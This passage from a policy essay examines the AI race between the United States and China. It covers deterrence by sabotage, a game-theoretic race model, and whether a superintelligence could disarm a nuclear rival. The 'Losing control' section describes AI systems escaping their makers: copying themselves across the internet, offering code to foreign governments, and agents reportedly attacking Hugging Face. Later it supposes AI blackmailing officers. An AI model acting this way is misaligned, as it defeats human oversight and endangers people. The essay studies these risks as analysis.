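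### Would rivals see it coming?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) wrote RAND's first reply, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which comments on the proposal as a whole. Wildeford and Delaney built on it when they compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence point by point.

Progress toward superintelligence is harder to recognize than a nuclear launch, which satellites and radar can detect and trace to the country responsible. A country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. It might also hide its work or spread it over many sites. Even if it works in the open, outsiders may be unable to tell how dangerous a new model is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that deterrence depends on countries observing each other's progress, and that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues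 admit.

A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article defended the plan and proposed drawing a clear line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without humans. The commenter argued that this stage would probably last months, long enough for rivals to notice and interfere.

Such a line is better than none, but companies may reach it gradually. At Anthropic, for example, AI's share of the research grew over months, and nobody could have seen this from a satellite. A data centre uses a lot of electricity whether it is answering customers' questions or running automated researchers, so a rival needs spies or inspectors inside to tell the difference.

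Spies have a reasonable chance of noticing a takeoff that lasts months, but if it lasts only hours, rivals would have to attack before it begins, on suspicion alone. The people most convinced that takeoff will be very fast should therefore expect the earliest attacks, based on the weakest evidence.

### Could they destroy enough?

A rival's attack puts it ahead only if the attack delays the leader by more than the gap between them. If the rival is four months behind, a six-month delay would put it in first place, at least until the leader struck back, while a two-month delay would only shorten the lead.

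Wildeford and Delaney doubt that cyberattacks alone would be enough. The leader could rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere, and newer methods may let it spread a training run over many sites. Destroying half of the leader's compute wouldn't necessarily halve its progress. With a λ of 0.5 in the growth equation, research would continue at 71% of its previous speed. The weights are even easier to save, since the leader can keep copies in several places.

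In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, so data centres are no longer off limits in war. But Iran was already in a conflict with the United States, and neither host country has nuclear weapons.

### Would they risk a war?

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which makes any open attack extremely dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination later than nuclear war now. If Washington expects them to decide this, it has less reason to take their threat to attack seriously. The other side can also deter a maiming attack, unlike nuclear retaliation.

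In another RAND study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash describe what makes such a war more or less likely. They distinguish between the temptation to fight to secure the benefits of AGI and the temptation to fight to deny them to a rival. Rendall and colleagues cite their work and Wildeford and Delaney's to support the view that it is hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Officials may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

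Rendall and colleagues don't rule it out, though. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. A government might take a similar risk if it could plainly see an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's laboratories. The danger is greater because Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and the superpowers already disagree about its status.

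Katzke and Futerman think a rival might try a limited attack, hoping that neither side would let it grow into a nuclear war. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. That is weak evidence, since the players didn't face the real losses of a war. History also gives some reason to doubt that a rival would attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it didn't attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

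Quiet sabotage seems much more likely than bombing. It costs less, the attacker can deny it, and the victim may not be sure it happened. But it works poorly as a deterrent, because an attack can't frighten a government that never notices it. Sabotage might still slow the leader enough for a rival to catch up.

Other RAND researchers prefer to remove the reasons for attacking. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first, drawing on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A state that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to race or strike first. This assumes that a state can survive such a breakthrough,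 which believers in a decisive advantage deny.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman use the possibility of attack in a broader argument against racing. They accept the premises of the case for an American race to superintelligence, which are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that if both premises are true, racing is self-defeating.

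If the advantage really is decisive, China should see an American project as a threat to its existence and consider attacking it. Katzke and Futerman find only three reasons China might not attack. It might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no race to win. The United States might hide the project, but a project that needs so much power, equipment and staff is hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, but then the race is so close that the United States could easily lose it and would have no time to spare for safety.

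Losing control of an AI system would also be more dangerous if the system were powerful enough to give one state a decisive advantage. A system that could defeat every army in the world could defeat the army of the country that built it. Losing control would also be more likely, because the system would probably have to improve extremely fast to get so far ahead of every other AI system. Its makers would then have little time to check whether their methods of control still work.

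If AI gave a state a decisive advantage over other states, whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over the rest of the country. That could be a company, a project leader or part of the security services. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far easier, so an American victory could destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

The argument is strong against people who hold both premises and want only security. It is weaker against a government that wants dominance for its own sake, which might race because its rivals hadn't yet understood what was at stake. It is also weaker against someone who expects a gradual economic lead like the one in Sytsma's model. Katzke and Futerman reply that rivals would see such a lead coming and that its benefits would spread across borders.

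One analysis concludes that the race is a trust dilemma, in which a state should hold back whenever it expects the other to. In its example, two states that both hold back get 10 points each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a state would do better by racing whatever the other did.

With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if a state sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. But the result depends heavily on the value of 2 given to racing alone. If that value were 9, the state would need to be more than 50% confident, and if it were more than 10, racing would be better even if the rival were certain to hold back. Someone who thinks superintelligence would bring safe and lasting supremacy will give racing alone a high value, so people who disagree about the danger will also disagree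 about this number.

Katzke and Futerman also show how fear can lead a cautious government to race. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider both outcomes equally bad, they will build it. An inspection system that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse their decision.

### Losing control

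If a state loses control of its superintelligence, it loses its lead to that system. Rendall and colleagues treat loss of control as the third risk of an AI race, after being overtaken and starting a war, and as the only one of the three without precedent in earlier arms races.

One argument is that building AGI is faster and easier if nobody worries about making it safe. On this view, a race rewards carelessness, diverts time and money from safety research and makes it harder for rivals to work on safety together. The least careful project may decide the outcome for everyone. For example, if five projects each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their errors were independent, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would release such a system.

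Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead so that it could use part of it to work on safety. His reasoning is sound if the lead is long. But a country four months ahead that stops for three months of testing will be only one month ahead afterwards, and in a fast race it may not dare to stop at all. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumed China wouldn't attack in the meantime and that Washington would want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would have the right goals.

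An uncontrolled system could also end the state's monopoly directly. Rendall and colleagues note that it could copy itself across the internet, and they quote a suggestion that it might send its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments and offer to help them dominate the world. That is speculation, but systems far short of superintelligence have already acted outside their makers' control, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

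Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Hendrycks and colleagues think that automating AI research at full speed with today's safeguards would probably lead to loss of control. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review of the evidence that found it hard to be extremely confident in either direction.

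### A model of the race

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how much a government would have to fear losing control before it chose to pause. Their model has two states, a leader and a follower, and each must either race or pause. The choice depends on these quantities:

- Δ, the capability gap, is how far the leader is ahead.
- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0, when losing costs nothing, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
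- C is the cost of catastrophe, compared with the value of winning safely.
- σ is the uncertainty in the race.
- s is the chance that a system is safe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs both states C. If both make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

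P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A state that races while the other pauses improves its chances, by an amount that depends on B = (1 − s)/σ. Let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state will pause, provided its rival pauses too, if

C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) · (1 − e^(−B)) · Q − 1

It will pause even though its rival races if

C ≥ (sW / (1 − s)) · (e^B − 1) · Q − 1

The second threshold is higher, because pausing alone lets the rival get ahead. Setting W to 1 and σ to 0.1, as in one of the cases that Roussel and colleagues plot, gives these results for different values of C:

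| Capability gap | Leader's chance of winning | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A large lead can make the leading state more careful and its rival more reckless. When the two states are level and C is 3, racing and pausing are both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other. With the same C and a gap of 0.2, the leader feels safe enough to pause, but the follower races because it has no other hope of winning.

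In the model, W represents how much states believe the winner would gain, so it captures their belief in a decisive advantage. If two evenly matched states thought the winner would gain only half as much, W would be 0.5 and the two thresholds would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.3 and 3.9. The states would then agree to pause over a much smaller danger. Persuading governments that the prize is smaller than they think could therefore improve safety as much as persuading them that the danger is greater.

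More uncertainty also favours a pause. If σ doubles to 0.2 and W stays at 1, the thresholds for level states fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. One side always wins in Roussel and colleagues' equations, so σ measures how much luck affects which side wins, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Even when both states pause, one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence and the advantage that goes with it. The model doesn't cover a permanent ban, which would have no winner.

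They admit to other simplifications. There are only two states, each chooses only once, and the race ends when one succeeds. The 15% risk comes from surveys of researchers, but governments will act on their own estimates. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and point to open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. But the American government now talks mostly about winning the race.

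### Whose system would it be?

All these arguments treat the leading state as the owner of the system, but in the United States, private companies build and run the best models.

The US government can stop a company from supplying an AI system, as it showed in June 2026, when its export-control order led Anthropic to disable its latest models for everyone. Getting a company to use its system for the government's purposes is much harder, and an order that switches a model off gives the state no military advantage.

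To command such a system, the government would need the weights, enough computers to run them, and people who understand how the system behaves. Most of those people work for the company. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how the government could bring everything together by using the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to move chips to a guarded compound in the desert. But many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. If the government extended its June 2026 ban on foreign users to the laboratories themselves, it would exclude some of the people building the system. Moving everyone else would take time, and the leading state might have only a few months to spare.

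Rivals would also see the state take over the leading AI company. Rivals who had tolerated a company selling chatbots might see a military compound full of AI chips as the start of a bid for dominance. The takeover could therefore provoke an attack just as the state gained the company's lead.

If the government waited, it might come to depend on a company with far better advice, hackers and planners than its own. Katzke and Futerman's warning about a coup applies to company executives as much as to generals. An existing contract, officials already working inside the company and a tested chain of command would help, but the government would have to arrange them before the takeoff. In a takeoff lasting hours, the people already operating the system, who might not work for the state, would make the first decisions.

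## Could the leader overcome a nuclear-armed rival?

Even if the leading state keeps its lead and controls its superintelligence, a rival with nuclear weapons could destroy its cities. To dominate that rival, the leader would have to remove the rival's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike.

Nuclear weapons protect countries that would otherwise be almost helpless. Fearon gives the example of North Korea in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% as many people as the United States. Before nuclear weapons existed, a determined great power could have overrun it, but now its missiles make it fairly safe from invasion.

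Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made a similar point about Russia on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but Washington still has limited leverage on the issues Moscow cares about most, because Moscow can always threaten to raise the risk of nuclear war.

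### How nuclear forces survive

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar barely works under water, so navies mostly have to listen for them, but the sea distorts sound and growing ship traffic adds noise. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels or under bridges and move at night or under cloud cover. Leaders can shelter in command posts deep underground. Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, notes that better targeting wouldn't help an attacker against a bunker 700 metres down. Britain relies on submarines alone, but the United States spreads its weapons over submarines, bombers and fixed silos, so an attacker would have to defeat all three at once.

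### The case for a disarming strike

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would make these protections obsolete. In Situational Awareness, he argues that a state with a lead of a couple of years could destroy a rival's nuclear forces without suffering significant casualties. Better sensors would find even the quietest submarines. Millions of drones the size of mice could cross the border unnoticed and sabotage the rival's weapons. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He also thinks science might produce something new, such as a way to deactivate nuclear weapons remotely.

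Rendall and colleagues note that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, among others, worry that AI could reveal the locations of submarines and mobile launchers or enable a missile shield to stop every missile. This is partly why the three expect rivals to sabotage an AI project.

Pimpale (2026) gives the most detailed version of the argument in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He argues that a disarming strike is physically possible but has always been too expensive. The attacker has to prevent the rival from launching as soon as it detects incoming missiles, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept whatever survives. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware tenfold, so a leading state could afford all the necessary projects at once.

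The attacker's leaders would also have to be willing to kill an enormous number of people. Cold War planners expected radioactive fallout from such a strike to kill tens of millions. Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles with much smaller warheads could reduce the deaths to tens of thousands, a toll governments have accepted in other wars.

### Finding every submarine and launcher

An attacker could use AI to combine faint signals that human analysts would miss. These might come from sonar, instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the local magnetic field, and radar satellites that spot a moving submarine's wake. According to Pimpale, satellites with lasers might detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Neither kind of satellite could follow a submarine continuously, so the attacker would also need underwater drones to trail it.

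From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. But the Soviet Union also had missiles on land, so finding its submarines would not have been enough to disarm it.

Winter-Levy thinks the physics of the sea would still make the search for submarines extremely difficult. Most underwater drones can't stay out for long, and an attacker would have to put some of its sensors in waters where the rival could sabotage them. The rival could also jam signals or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. Fearon reports a suggestion that, if submarines did become easy to find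 in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move theirs to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies can't follow.

Mobile launchers are probably easier to find. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so an AI system would have plenty of pictures to learn from, and the United States already collects more satellite data than its analysts can examine. AI could shrink an attacker's search area by orders of magnitude. Lalwani answers that the defender could hang netting over roads, build decoys or, in a crisis, shoot down satellites.

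Even driving faster would make the rival's mobile launchers harder to hit. Pimpale notes that a missile fired on a low path from a submarine close to the coast could travel 2,000 kilometres in about 10 minutes. In that time, a launcher moving at 60 kilometres an hour could go 10 kilometres in any direction, so on open ground it could be anywhere in an area of 314 square kilometres. At 90 kilometres an hour, the area grows to about 700 square kilometres. An attacker that watched the launcher continuously could redirect the missile in flight, but only if the missile could receive new instructions and the rival hadn't blinded the satellites.

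### Why 95% success is not enough

Suppose a rival has 12 missile submarines at sea, and each attack on one of them succeeds or fails independently of the others. If p is the chance of destroying each submarine, the chance of destroying all 12 is p^12. For a 90% chance of destroying them all,

p = 0.9^(1/12) ≈ 0.991

Each attack must therefore succeed about 99.1% of the time.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all 12 | Average number of survivors |
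|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 1.2 |
| 95% | 54% | 0.6 |
| 99% | 89% | 0.12 |
| 99.1% | 90% | 0.11 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.01 |

If the rival also had 100 mobile launchers, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9% against each of the 112 targets. Even one failure could be devastating, because a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that even a 95% effective strike would not change the stakes. If it destroyed 95% of an arsenal of 200 warheads, 10 would survive, enough to hit ten cities. If "95% effective" instead means a 95% chance of destroying the whole arsenal, the attacker's leaders would face a one-in-20 chance of nuclear retaliation. A government might accept those odds if it believed its rival was about to attack, but it would have to be extraordinarily reckless to accept them merely to dominate its rival.

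The attacker also couldn't know its true success rate in advance. To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that an attack works at least 99.1% of the time, it would need about 340 successes in a row. It could practise on its own submarines and in simulations, but it couldn't rehearse a strike on the rival's fleet. Fearon contrasts this with running a national air traffic system, which is also very complex but which people can test and correct as they go.

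A superintelligence might build a much better simulation, but it would still need information about the rival's equipment, crews and plans, and the rival would have falsified some of it. Lalwani asks how a president would react to an AI system that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president would have to trust the system enough to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons, since one overlooked decoy or hidden submarine could lead to devastating retaliation.

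### Missile defence

An attacker with good missile defences could leave more of its rival's warheads intact in a first strike. If 10 warheads survived and the defences had an independent 90% chance of stopping each, they would stop all 10 about 35% of the time. With a 99% chance against each, they would stop all 10 about 90% of the time. So a first strike combined with missile defences might succeed where either alone would fail. But if a single submarine with 200 warheads survived, the 99% defences would let two through on average.

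Situational Awareness cites Iran's attack on Israel as evidence of how good missile defence can become. Aschenbrenner says Israel and its allies intercepted 99% of about 300 missiles, but many of the weapons were slow drones rather than missiles, and none carried a nuclear warhead. A defence that stopped 99% of 300 nuclear warheads would still let about three through, and so would fail.

Cost has been another obstacle to missile defense. In Pimpale's example, a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to add more missiles. He then supposes that AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million. The defender could then stop each new missile for a tenth of its price.

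But that is a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one. A tenfold reduction would cut the interceptor's cost to $1 million, the same as the missile's, and cheap decoys could still give the rival the advantage.

Even a tenfold reduction would be hard to achieve. Pimpale looked at the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending and administration another 21% or 22%. If AI did all of that work for free, 31% to 51% of the costs would remain, which is only a two- or threefold reduction. The rest of the reduction would have to come from production, including the parts that the companies buy. Pimpale thinks many of these parts could become much cheaper. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

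Fearon argues that the rival could get around even an excellent shield in many ways. It could build missiles that change course at random, or put warheads into partial orbits so they approach from unexpected directions. If it feared the leader would take over its communications with missiles in flight, it could program them on isolated computers before launch and send no further instructions. It could also avoid missiles altogether. Russia has worked on a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences, and such weapons might wait on the seabed. Fearon also asks why a state couldn't smuggle in small nuclear bombs and hide them in cities, given the huge quantities of drugs smuggled into the United States every year.

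These countermeasures would be horrifying, and Fearon acknowledges that trying to restore deterrence would bring new dangers. A government that hid bombs in foreign cities would have to trust the people guarding them, and an accident or discovery could start the war that the bombs were supposed to prevent. But the countermeasures would make it very hard for the leader to know that it was safe.

### Disabling the command network

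The calculation for 12 submarines treats each attack as independent of the others. That is reasonable for vessels scattered across an ocean, but all 12 may wait for orders from the same government through the same transmitters and use the same software, so a single flaw could cut off the whole fleet.

Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of disabling any one submarine. If the attempts are independent, the chance of disabling all 12 is 0.3^12, or about one in two million. Now suppose the submarines depend on one command network and the attacker has a 30% chance of shutting it down. The chance of stopping all 12 is then 30%. Twelve more submarines would make the first plan hopeless but would do nothing to stop the second. (A new method of detection could have a similar effect if every submarine of the same design gave itself away in the same manner.)

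Cyberattacks deserve to be taken more seriously than the leader's other options. According to Rodriguez's summary of the interview, they may be the most plausible way to prevent a nuclear response. AI has also improved quickly at hacking, and the leader wouldn't have to build thousands of satellites or interceptors first.

Fearon replies that states already separate their nuclear systems from other networks to a significant degree and could separate them much more thoroughly. Some orders have to travel by radio, but he would be surprised if a state couldn't protect them with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. However, Stuxnet infected an isolated network, and an AI system might get around the codes by finding an officer it could bribe or blackmail. Fearon has no answer to a system that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, although he doubts that nuclear weapons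 would then be the biggest problem.

States can also keep backups that don't depend on the network. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister with orders in case an attack has destroyed the government. The Soviet Union developed the "dead hand", a system to partly automate the decision to retaliate. Such backups replace one shared point of failure with several separate ones, but they increase the risk that someone launches by mistake.

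Even a successful cyberattack on the rival's command network would leave its weapons intact. As Fearon points out, the effect would be temporary, so the leader would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival restored contact. The leader also couldn't be sure that the attack had worked everywhere, because submarines on patrol normally keep silent, so one that had lost contact with headquarters would sound the same as one that was obeying orders.

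The leader could also target the rival's early-warning system. Pimpale doubts that AI could take it over, but thinks AI might confuse or delay it long enough for the leader's first missiles to land. However, a government that suddenly lost the ability to detect incoming missiles might assume it was under attack and launch its own.

### Weapons that don't yet exist

Aschenbrenner also expects weapons a thousand times as destructive as today's, but these would add little for a state that can already destroy its rival's cities. The leader's own cities would remain exposed until it could stop the rival from striking back.

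Small hidden drones are a better candidate. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones it had smuggled deep into the country. Fearon cites the attack as evidence that a state can get weapons past a watchful enemy, but it also supports Aschenbrenner's argument, because the targets included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. But the operation took about a year and a half to prepare, according to Ukraine's president, and it hit aircraft parked in the open. Drones of this kind couldn't reach a submarine on patrol.

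Aschenbrenner suggests that the leading state could also use drones to threaten to kill every enemy leader, or release a disease and withhold the cure. He imagines pathogens that target one ethnic group, though Fearon thinks human genetic variation would make this difficult. A disease takes days to spread, and submarine crews at sea would be out of its reach and could still carry out orders to retaliate. Those orders would also make killing the leaders very dangerous.

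### What could happen within hours

Most of the routes around a nuclear deterrent look much slower once construction time is included:

| Route | What AI might do within hours | What would take months or years |
|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines and launchers | Re-examine data from existing sensors | Build satellites, seabed sensors and underwater drones |
| Missile defence | Improve the software of existing interceptors | Build thousands of interceptors and put them in place |
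| Attacking the command network | Exploit flaws in systems it can already reach | Get into isolated systems, unless spies have already done so |
| New weapons | Design them | Test, manufacture and deploy them |

The United States doesn't plan to launch the first satellite of the radar constellation Pimpale describes until 2028, and he expects the whole programme in the mid-2030s. In a takeoff lasting hours, the leader would have to fight with the sensors, missiles and submarines it already owned. Missiles are also too slow to disarm a distant rival "within minutes". Even on a low, fast path, a missile takes about 10 minutes to travel 2,000 kilometres, and an ordinary intercontinental missile takes around half an hour to reach its target.

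So the fastest version of the claim depends on the middle column of the table. One item in that column, a sudden improvement in how a state analyses its existing intelligence, might be invisible to other states, Winter-Levy warns. A rival could see a new missile shield going up and respond, but it might not learn that software had just located its launchers.

He says the most important factor is whether AI produces military advantage faster than the threatened states can adapt. If it does, even for a few months, those states are vulnerable during that time. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that a takeoff lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond, though a jump in AI ability might take it by surprise.

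The rival's best countermeasures also take time. It can't build new submarines in a week, but it could send its existing ones to sea, disperse its launchers and raise its alert level, perhaps within hours or days. Those steps would make a disarming strike harder and an accidental war more likely. Rendall and colleagues note that fear of a first strike could make governments quick to launch even if no state could carry one out.

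The leader's own institutions would slow it down too. Winter-Levy expects armed forces to take much longer to test a new system and adapt their plans to it than AI takes to invent it, especially when a mistake could mean nuclear war. A government could skip these steps only by letting an untested AI decide when to strike.

### Coercion without a strike

The leader might not need to attack, since its rivals might give in first. Pimpale argues that a state able to disarm its rivals would have enormous leverage, because it could credibly threaten to win almost any war.

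Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but has been unable to make it give up its nuclear programme, and Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than the United States cares about removing him.

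Even an imperfect ability to disarm a rival could give the leader a serious bargaining advantage. A government that expected to lose one city to retaliation might take risks that it would never take if it expected to lose 100. The rival, knowing this, might concede more. But the advantage depends on both sides believing an estimate of those losses that neither can test.

The leader would have the most freedom on matters that the rival didn't consider vital. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state win a conventional war over marginal territory, or help China disable American forces in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. A leader could also become much more powerful by making a long series of small demands, none of which was worth a nuclear war. But if it demanded the rival's surrender or a change of government, the threat of nuclear retaliation would again be believable.

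Even against enemies without nuclear weapons, as Winter-Levy notes, overwhelming technology didn't give the United States political control of Vietnam or Afghanistan.

### Can humans judge what a superintelligence could do?

All these arguments rely on human ideas about what is possible. Rendall and colleagues quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh's claim that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God", and add that people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

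Fearon's countermeasures answer the attacks that he and others have thought of, so they don't prove that deterrence would survive attacks no one has foreseen. Similarly, a gorilla that had prepared for bigger gorillas would not have prepared for rifles. Fearon doubts the value of trying to define something we can't currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. For example, viruses killed people long before anyone knew what a virus was.

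But the objection doesn't make a successful disarming strike likely. If humans can't judge what a superintelligence could do, they can't know that it could find every submarine, or that it would take hours. Humans didn't defeat gorillas through intelligence alone, since the rifle also required mines, workshops and many failed designs. A superintelligence might shorten that process enormously, but the comparison with gorillas gives no reason to think it could do without the mines and workshops.

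Some limits on prediction also seem likely to hold for any intelligence. Fearon gives the example of a general who chooses a plan of attack by tossing a coin in private. No computer can know the result before the general gives the order, unless it can observe the room. A submarine captain could choose a route in the same way. A superintelligence could still find the submarine with a good enough sensor, but it couldn't work out the position by reasoning alone.

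The objection also weakens the case for trying to win the race. Fearon argues that if superintelligence could do literally anything, no system of accountability would be secure enough for a country to trust even its own leaders with it. Rendall and colleagues go further and doubt that those leaders would still be in control.
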